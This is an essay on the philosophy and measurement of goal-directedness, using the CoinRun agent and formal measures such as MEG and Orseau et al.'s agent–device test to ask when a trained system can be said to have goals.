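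*Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) proposes that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. The more interpretation a pattern needs, the less real it is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute's account of the paper gives the example of researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. Similarly, with a long enough list of special instructions, one could interpret any sufficiently changeable object as playing chess, but the chess would come from the instructions rather than the object.

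If we apply this criterion to internal states as well as behaviour, it can distinguish systems that act identically, such as the two programs at the junction. We can interpret one program's stored scores as preferences using a very short scheme, while the other program has no scores. But a short scheme may be hard to find for a trained network, and failure to find one would not prove that none exists.

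Dennett also claims that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. His example is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What the sign means to passers-by predicts its effect better than its colour or lettering does. Dennett is right that this is a causal claim, since anyone can test it by changing the sign. But a rule can compress a record of behaviour without passing such a test. The cheese rule and the yellow rule compress the first thousand moves equally well, but they predict different results if someone dyes the cheese.

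### What kind of realism remains

In "Pattern and Being", the philosopher John Haugeland objected that Dennett switches between treating a pattern as something an observer recognises and as something meant to be independent of any particular observer. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that the two ideas coincide, because some observer could in principle recognise any series that isn't random, even if that observer had to be the whole universe. This reply keeps the definition consistent by making "recognisable" mean little more than "compressible".

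Haugeland had a richer view, on which recognising an object means holding it to standards that it could fail to meet. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* gives chess as perhaps the clearest case. If a bishop moves straight ahead, either a player has broken the rules or the piece isn't a bishop. A stray dot in one of Dennett's frames breaks no rule. The 50 exceptions in the mouse's record are similar, because the record doesn't show whether the mouse made a mistake, wanted something else for a moment, or never wanted the cheese as such. Yet people who say that the mouse wants the cheese usually mean that it sometimes makes mistakes.

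Dennett called his position "mild realism", but after Haugeland and others attacked the label, he admitted that it was at least a tactical mistake. A limited form of the position is still defensible. Once we have fixed the situations, the data and the language, how much a given goal compresses a system's behaviour is an objective fact, even if the system contains no representation of the goal. This compression is a matter of degree, and we can have equally good grounds for calling rival goals real.

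## Where error, function and "ought" come from

A record of a mouse's moves doesn't show which were mistakes, so calling a move a mistake adds a standard that the mouse failed to meet. Anything with a goal can fail to reach it. A naturalist who ascribes goals therefore has to find such standards among the facts that science describes, and it isn't obvious how facts about what things do could settle what they ought to have done.

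### Norms as engineering

Quine faced a version of this problem in the theory of knowledge, which he wanted to make part of psychology. Critics such as Jaegwon Kim objected that psychology can describe how people form beliefs but can't establish which beliefs are justified. Since knowledge requires justification, Kim thought Quine had abandoned the subject.

Quine answered this kind of charge in his "Reply to Morton White" (1986) by saying that the norms of inquiry are a branch of engineering. Statistics shows that the gambler's fallacy is an error, and psychology shows the same of wishful thinking. People who want to predict well ought to avoid both, where "ought" means only that avoiding them works. Quine wrote that the normative "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed". The terminal parameter is the goal, which for inquiry is truth or successful prediction.

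The same analysis works for the CoinRun agent. Once someone specifies getting the coin as the end, "the agent should have turned back" means roughly that it would have got the coin if it had turned back.

Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, distinguishes seven versions of the objection to Quine and finds that the engineering reply answers four of them. Kim's objection fails if it means that science can't produce norms at all. Physics, for example, implies that a rocket with enough fuel to reach escape velocity is better for going into space than one without. Scientific results can also be advice about how to do research. By measuring blood flow and electrical activity in the brain at the same time, neuroscientists learned that blood flow scans are good for finding areas that are receiving or processing signals, but poor for finding areas that are sending them.

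The versions that survive concern whether the end is worth pursuing. Wrenn compares two pieces of advice: eat with friends to get the most out of dinner, and shoot up with friends to get the most out of heroin. Engineering might support both, but it doesn't show that either end is worth having. Quine seems to have thought that inquiry needs only norms that are relative to an end. Wrenn complains that Quine's only reason was that a naturalistic theory can't supply any others.

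For goal ascription, it matters less whether an end is worthwhile. A burglar who picks the wrong lock has failed, whatever we think of burglary. The difficulty is saying which end belongs to the system. Wrenn points out that a hammer makes a bad airfoil even if nobody ever tries to fly one. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent is bad at collecting coins, good at reaching the wall and bad at chess, but nobody would say that it failed at chess. Every end anyone can describe has an engineering norm, so something else must determine which norm applies.

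In ordinary engineering, the end comes from what people want. Critics have objected that this makes technology a poor model for Quine, because technology presupposes the intentions he excluded from strict science. Even his phrase "truth-seeking" describes an inquirer who is trying to do something. The hammer example answers part of this objection, since causal facts determine how well a means serves an end whether or not anyone has adopted that end. But Quine still needs to explain what it is for someone to have an end.

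Quine wrote in a note that natural selection "dissolved final cause into efficient cause" (quoted in Hubálek, 2025, *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*). A final cause is what something is for, and an efficient cause is what brought it about. If the right kind of history can determine what a thing is for, perhaps nobody has to intend that purpose.

### The vending machine in Panama

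*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) develops this idea with the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state, and physics explains both responses equally well. The machine counts as a quarter detector that makes mistakes, rather than a faultless detector of quarters and slugs, only because its designers and owners want it to detect quarters.

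Dennett then imagines someone moving the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 match American quarters in size, weight and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine works as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting an American quarter is now an error.

Dennett agrees with Millikan that selection determines when the standard for a correct response changes. If the Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder in Panama chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, the machine is correct the first time it accepts one. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, though someone may soon notice that the machine is useful and start using it.

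A company that needed a program to run to the end of each level could adopt the CoinRun agent in the same way, and running past the coin would no longer be an error. The agent's parameters, and so its behaviour in every level, would stay the same. A standard that depends on what users want can therefore change without any change in what the agent will do.

Many philosophers accept all this about vending machines but deny that it applies to people. When Dennett raised such a case with Fodor, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. An artefact's states are about things only because people give the artefact a use, whereas people's thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else's purposes.

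Dennett answers with a story about someone who wants to hibernate until 2401 and builds a giant robot to protect the capsule they sleep in. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may be bad for its owner. According to Fodor and others, its planning still has only derived intentionality. But Dennett thinks human beings are in the same position because organisms are, as Richard Dawkins described them, survival machines for their genes.

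1. If a design process produced a system to serve some purpose, the system's states have only derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is.
2. Natural selection is a design process of this kind, and it produced human beings.
3. So human thoughts have only derived intentionality.

Someone who dislikes the conclusion can reject the first premise and say that a robot able to make its own plans has intentionality of its own. That option is awkward for anyone who relied on the premise to deny that machines have such intentionality. The other option is to reject the second premise, on the grounds that natural selection has no purposes to pass on.

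Dennett grants that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he argues that it is still sensitive to reasons. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for food, but neither the cuckoo nor any designer had this reason in mind. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating.

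If Dennett is right, behaviour can fall short of a standard that nobody has ever represented. He also accepts that the standard may be indefinite. When the evidence equally supports two accounts of a trait's function, he thinks there is no further fact about which is correct.

### Functions with a history

Larry Wright gave the idea a general form in a 1973 article. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith credits that article with reorienting the debate. In Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping blood is the heart's function, for example, because it explains why hearts are there and is a result of their being there. The formula covers deliberate design as well as natural selection.

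It also counts too many things as functions. In a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices a leak in a gas hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and releasing gas is a result of the leak, but nobody would say that the leak is for releasing gas.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) avoids this result by requiring a history of copying or production. Roughly, a thing has F as its *proper function* if it has copied features from earlier things that did F partly because of those features, and it exists because they did F. A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own function is to do F by making things of that kind. Millikan (2021) argues in *A Bet With Peacocke* that this second route allows something quite new to have a function that depends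 on evolutionary history.

Polo Camacho and Symons (2021) note in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation* that Millikan's theory of meaning, unlike most others, appeals to evolutionary history. This history matters because it lets a thing have a function that it can't perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump blood, and a broken can opener may be unable to open cans, but that is still what they are for.

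Millikan contrasts this with Robert Cummins's definition, under which a part's function is what it can contribute to the workings of a larger system. By that definition, a can opener that can't open cans doesn't have the function of opening them, and clouds arguably have the function of making rain. Cummins's definition helps explain how a system works, but it doesn't provide a standard that the system could fail to meet.

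### Flies and pellets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions. The standard test case is a frog that snaps at flies but will also snap at a lead pellet tossed to it. When it snaps at the pellet, the signal from its eye is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small dark moving thing". One can explain away any apparent error like this by giving the signal a less demanding meaning. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this sort of indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories.

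A common reply is to look at how the animal uses the signal. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. Similarly, snapping helped the frog's ancestors when what they swallowed was food. On this view, the pellet makes the frog's signal false, even though the frog can't tell pellets from flies.

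The reply doesn't settle the choice between "fly" and "food", because the frog's ancestors got both at once. Millikan accepts that natural selection can leave such questions open, but she thinks they stay local rather than spreading through a whole set of interpretations, as they do in Quine's and Davidson's arguments. She adds that poor evidence about past selection leaves a function underdetermined but not indeterminate.

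Dennett is less optimistic. Many animals, from fish to humans, have a detector for patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that they have it because few things in nature show this symmetry except another animal facing you. Dennett asks whether the detector signals "symmetry", "someone is looking at you" or "predator", and thinks we can answer only by working out what the detector is good for.

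Millikan seems to be right about the pellet, since there is no plausible history in which eating lead helped frogs flourish. Dennett's doubts are more reasonable when several descriptions fit the same useful effect.

### Whether training can replace evolution

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could give a system's states functions that did not depend on anyone's intentions. He told Dennett that engineers could perhaps create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong. Nothing in an animal's life marks such a line, but engineers often stop training a network and fix its parameters, so Fodor's objection has less force for trained networks.

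In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, and the algorithm then changes its parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η A ∇ log π(a | s).

The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and η is a small number that keeps each step short. If A is positive, the network becomes more likely to act that way in similar situations. If A is negative, it becomes less likely to do so. The CoinRun agent's training used a refinement of this rule.

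An argument that training gives a model its goal could run like this.

1. If a process kept a disposition because of a certain effect, then the disposition's function is to produce that effect, and it fails when it doesn't.
2. Reinforcement learning keeps dispositions because of effects that bring reward.
3. CoinRun's training kept the agent's disposition to go right because going right led to the coin.
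4. So the function of this disposition is to reach the coin, and it fails when the agent runs past.
5. A system's goal is whatever its dispositions have the function of bringing about.
6. So the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin.

Natural selection works on a population of copies, while training repeatedly alters one network. This difference need not undermine the second premise, because Millikan's definition is meant to cover learned behaviour as well as inherited organs. A better objection is that each update also changes what the network would do in situations that had nothing to do with the reward. Some of a trained network's dispositions are therefore by-products with no function. The agent's habit of jumping at the right-hand wall indefinitely may be one. In training, the coin was next to that wall and touching the coin ended the episode, so the habit had little chance to affect the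 reward.

The premise about the coin looks doubtful too, because an agent following the rule "go right" earned the same reward in training as one that sought the coin. The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* helps address this doubt. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green. The sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, CoinRun's training selected a disposition to go right, but it selected that disposition for bringing the figure into contact with coins, because the game's code gives a reward for touching the coin and not for reaching the wall.

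The function is clearer than it is for the frog, because programmers wrote down exactly what earns reward. One could still say that the function was to get reward rather than the coin, since going right led to the coin, the coin led to reward, and reward changed the parameters. This resembles the choice between "fly" and "food", and running past the coin is a failure either way.

The argument fails where it identifies goals with functions. A tortoise's shell has the function of protecting it, but the tortoise need not be trying to do anything when it grows one. Millikan remarks that growing a shell is a very smart thing for tortoises to do, although tortoises are not very smart. Like the design stance, an ascription based only on function also predicts behaviour in new situations poorly, because the function stays the same however often the agent runs past a coin.

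A more careful version of the argument would apply only to inner states. Millikan holds that explicit intentions have functions that match their contents, so an intention to get the coin has the function of causing one to get it. To apply this account to a network, one would first have to find a state that plays the role of an intention.

The CoinRun agent does have a state whose errors are easy to identify. Training adjusted the critic's output to match the reward still to come, so the critic's function is to estimate that reward. When the critic gives a high estimate at the end of a level with no coin there, the estimate is wrong. But the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves, so its mistake is more like a false belief than a failed attempt.

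### Reward as cause and as aim

Even if a disposition's function is to obtain reward, the trained agent may not want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning generally will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that a reward function is better understood as something that shapes an agent's computations than as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

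In the update rule, reward affects the size and direction of a change in the parameters, through A, but the network need not perceive the reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, received only the pixels on the screen. If someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already had some and they helped produce the action.

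Turner would count an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward, so it suits an account of goals based on behaviour.

Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce agents that seek it, since evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that pursue only that. Selecting for reward also favours whatever goes along with reward, as the target's colour did in the maze experiments. This is compatible with Sober's distinction, because an agent can be selected *for* one effect and end up pursuing another that accompanied it.

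Turner is right that the reward function doesn't by definition determine an agent's aim. Whether some agents still come to pursue reward is an empirical question. The argument about how an agent would come to think about reward is weaker for language models, because they have usually learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

### The same weights by chance

Suppose a computer fills a network with random numbers and by luck produces exactly the CoinRun agent's parameters. If the network has a million 32-bit parameters, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance is one in 2 to the power of 32 million. But if it happened, the new network would dodge the same enemies and run past the same coins.

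On Millikan's definition, this network would have no functions. An ordinary copy of the agent's file inherits the original's functions, but the chance duplicate wasn't copied from anything or produced by selection, so it hasn't failed to perform any function when it runs past the coin. Millikan accepts the same result for people. If scattered molecules accidentally formed your exact double, the thing in its chest would not have the function of pumping blood.

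Philosophers usually discuss this problem as the case of Swampman, a duplicate of Donald Davidson that forms in a swamp after a lightning strike. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of its author's naturalistic colleagues, who gave this case as their most important reason for rejecting the view that mental content depends on selected functions.

Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like defining gold as the element with atomic number 79. On this definition, the double only appears to have purposes, just as fool's gold only looks like gold. She also argues, in line with her comparison to the map of Stockholm, that if a creature came to behave rationally by accident, we would be foolish to expect it to continue.

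This reply works well for animals but is much weaker for networks. Anyone can compare the two files, see that the parameters match, and predict everything the chance network will do by running the trained one. Those predictions depend on the network's present structure, not on its history. If the trained agent aims at the end of the level, it is hard to see why its duplicate doesn't. The only difference is that the duplicate would have no function.

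The duplicate could still fail, since its own dispositions might provide a standard of success. A system directed at an outcome often corrects for disturbances. If an agent tries another route when its way is blocked, being blocked counts as a setback for that agent, however the agent came to exist. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping at the wall did not correct for missing the coin. A defender of selected functions could reply that a tendency to correct doesn't show that the system *ought* to reach the outcome. That seems true, but saying that an agent tried and failed need not imply that it ought to have succeeded.

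### Failure, breakdown or another goal

These accounts can classify the same unwanted behaviour differently.

| What happens | Engineering norm | Selected function | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy kills the figure on its way right | Bad for reaching either the coin or the end | The agent fails to perform its function | A failed attempt |
| A damaged file leaves the figure standing still | Bad for reaching either the coin or the end | A malfunction, since a damaged copy keeps its function | A breakdown, which calls for another stance |
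| The figure runs past the coin | Bad for getting the coin, good for reaching the end | The agent fails to perform its function, though nothing has broken | Success at another goal |

The right fix for the agent depends on which of these has happened. If a file is damaged, replacing it fixes the breakdown. More practice on the original levels may help the agent survive enemies, but it gives the agent no reason to look for the coin anywhere except at the end. Changing where the coin appears in training greatly reduced this problem because it gave the agent a reason to look elsewhere.

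The last row of the table is consistent. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, it failed at what training had selected it for, but it may have succeeded at what it was pursuing. It also did what its designers wanted, since they had set out to produce an agent that would miss the coin.

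## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The CoinRun agent may have succeeded at a goal that nobody gave it, but a system can also reach an outcome by accident. Computer scientists have proposed several measures to distinguish the two cases. Most are calculations based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how probable it is that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device", given only its inputs and outputs. A device description links inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

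P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, gave to the observed actions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. The odds of agent to device are therefore M_g to M_d.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right around a grid containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over every value of ε. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each of which is the only best move towards the red balloon. Under the red goal, those moves have a probability of 1/11, so the average over the four goals is at least 1/44. A triangle choosing at random would make the same ten moves about once in a million tries.

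A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead. The table gives each description's score in nats, units of information equal to about 1.44 bits each. A lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
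| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats makes the odds more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only because the calculation allowed for such changes. Without that allowance, the agent description came to 92.14 nats, which was worse than the device description. A simple rule about turning predicts the wall-follower's behaviour much better than a goal of avoiding walls does, as Bennett's condition would suggest.

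A weakness of the test is that it can only compare the kinds of description it includes. It gave a 92% probability that the random triangle was a device. Yet treating each of the triangle's moves as a random choice among four equally likely directions would take 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is less than either description the test compared.

The result also depends on what counts as a device. If any computer program counts, the devices include one that takes a goal and works out the best actions. As Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, a device description is then never longer than the agent description plus that program. They suggest penalising programs for their running time as well as their length. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*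 (2024), examines what it means to treat a system, such as a thermostat, *as if* it were an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds.

A system doesn't have to plan to count as an agent on this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is very short.

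### A score instead of a verdict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance we can predict a policy by supposing that it optimises a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

To predict behaviour from a goal, we also have to assume something about competence. If we assumed a perfect optimiser, a single mistake would refute the ascription. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible, so that they assume nothing else about the agent. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call these maximum entropy policies. For a single decision, they have the form

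q(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is the situation, d is an action, U is the utility and the sum runs over all available actions d′. If β is zero, the policy chooses at random. As β grows, the policy takes the best action more and more reliably, and a negative β makes it favour the worst.

The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σₜ ( log q(dₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ],

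where π chooses the actions and n is the number of actions available. In other words, we find the maximum entropy policy that best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better it predicts each action than an even guess would.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

1. A maximum entropy policy moves towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The best fit makes this 0.8, which requires β = ln 2.
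2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. For an even guess, it is ln ½ = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69 nats per move. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so this mouse scores exactly 1 bit per move, and a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28. A record of a thousand moves by the 80% mouse would therefore take about 722 bits instead of 1,000. Dennett's compression criterion gives the same saving for a rule that is wrong 20% of the time, except that MEG doesn't count the bits needed to state the rule.

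### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, doesn't change the score, because MEG uses the β that fits best. If β were fixed, multiplying could change the score. With β = 1, for example, the formula predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 88% of the time, but doubling the utilities raises this to 98%.

The number we multiply by can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time gets the same score for wanting it, 0.19, as a mouse that reaches it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice, but only by assuming that agents don't act against their own goals.

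The score is never below zero, and a policy that chooses completely at random scores exactly zero. The maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. Tasks with more decisions or more options therefore allow higher scores. A system also scores zero for any outcome it can't affect.

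An observer with no particular utility function in mind can choose a variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score that any utility function over that variable achieves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week.

The theorem implies that an observer can find evidence of distant goals without waiting for the distant future, but also that MEG can't always distinguish a means from an end. In CoinRun, the agent's moves affected reward only through contact with the coin, so no agent could have a higher MEG score for reward than for touching the coin, even if reward was its only goal.

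### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in 2024 on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. With probability 0.3, wind moves it one square further up than its chosen action would. It receives 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

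They calculated one score using the actual reward, and another by training a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy. In the first experiment, the agents acted at random with probability ε and otherwise took the best action.

| ε | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
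| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As expected, both scores fell almost to zero as the agents became more random. In the second experiment, the goal region covered one to four squares, and each policy was optimal for its own region.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
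|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell as the region grew to three squares, then rose slightly at four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by noting that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does.

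The highest-scoring goal was therefore narrower than the goal for which the policy was optimal. If a system's goal is whichever one best predicts its behavior, then the agent wanted only the nearest squares. An experimenter would have to block those squares to find out whether the agent would go to the others instead.

A further problem is that an agent may have a goal but score low because it makes the wrong kind of mistake for the model. Across the two tables, an agent that never acted at random scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, but acting at random a tenth of the time seems to have reduced the score to 2.4. A likely reason is that maximum entropy policies seldom make disastrous mistakes, whereas these agents, when they acted at random, were as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. Armstrong and Mindermann's point about planners applies here too, since no one can infer a goal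 without assuming something about how the agent errs.

For the one-square goal, the search found a utility function that scored 34.3, lower than the actual reward's 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can stop before finding the best solution, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

### Choosing what to measure

MEG would be trivial if the utility function could depend on the system's own actions. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation would then get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does, as with the brick. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring effects on the world instead. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little, since writing text is what it does.

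Choosing the wrong variable can also make a score too low, because a system may look aimless if it is pursuing something the observer hasn't thought to measure. The score can change, too, if the observer records an outcome in finer detail, for example by noting how much cheese the mouse gets instead of only whether it gets any.

MEG also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move could end up in different parts of a maze and get very different scores. To calculate a score, the observer has to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

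### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The mouse would do better to choose left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse the opposite way. A mouse that adapts to both changes, once it has had the chance to learn about them, is choosing its moves for their effects.

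A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' test could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the test uses only the system's actual behaviour. They add that when a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that ascribing a goal to the system can't compress it further.

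Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes.

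On this view, the finished CoinRun agent is generally not an agent, though it still dodges enemies in levels it has never seen. The definition seems too strict for deciding when we may ascribe goals, but the test behind it is valuable because it concerns behaviour that a record of past moves can't reveal, and it doesn't require anyone to find a representation. A frozen model could also pass if it can learn of a change while running, as a person can when someone explains that the controls are reversed.

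MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", the rules that determine how other variables behave. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them. They also prefer to measure goal-directedness by degree rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. They concede that Kenton and colleagues' method may be better at distinguishing true goals from those that merely correlated with them in the situations observed.

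### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want cheese as much as any other mouse but find it less often. MEG would give it a lower score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given. Their measure is

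GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it fails at the task. One that does no better than chance scores 0.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and a model can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of about 10%. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To estimate how well a model could do, the researchers asked it separately to estimate the height of a single block. They then used its errors to simulate 10,000 attempts by a model that measured just as carefully during the full task.

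Suppose that two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, that careful measurement would let the model reach 16.8, and that it reaches 16.2. Its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height on paper, to build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do the same without being told the heights. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

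The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Scores rose a little when the models were encouraged and fell when they were discouraged. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the length of the conversation was not the main reason for low scores. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores can't be used to judge current models.

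Everitt and colleagues assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is also careless when estimating a single height, they will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort. They also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring to pursue that competing goal, and would then get a low score.

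### Newer measurements

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on grids where it can see the whole layout and has to reach a goal square. The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on grids seven squares wide and 78.7% on grids fifteen squares wide. Its accuracy fell from 100% with no walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the model's success did not depend on a habit such as favouring one direction.

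The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it. When there was no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A single score for reaching the goal square would not measure the key's influence.

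They also used the model's internal activity to estimate its beliefs about its own position and the goal's. On average, 57.9% of its mistaken moves would have been correct if the estimated positions had been the real ones. But overall, its moves fitted the real grid better than the estimated one, so the estimates are an imperfect guide to its beliefs.

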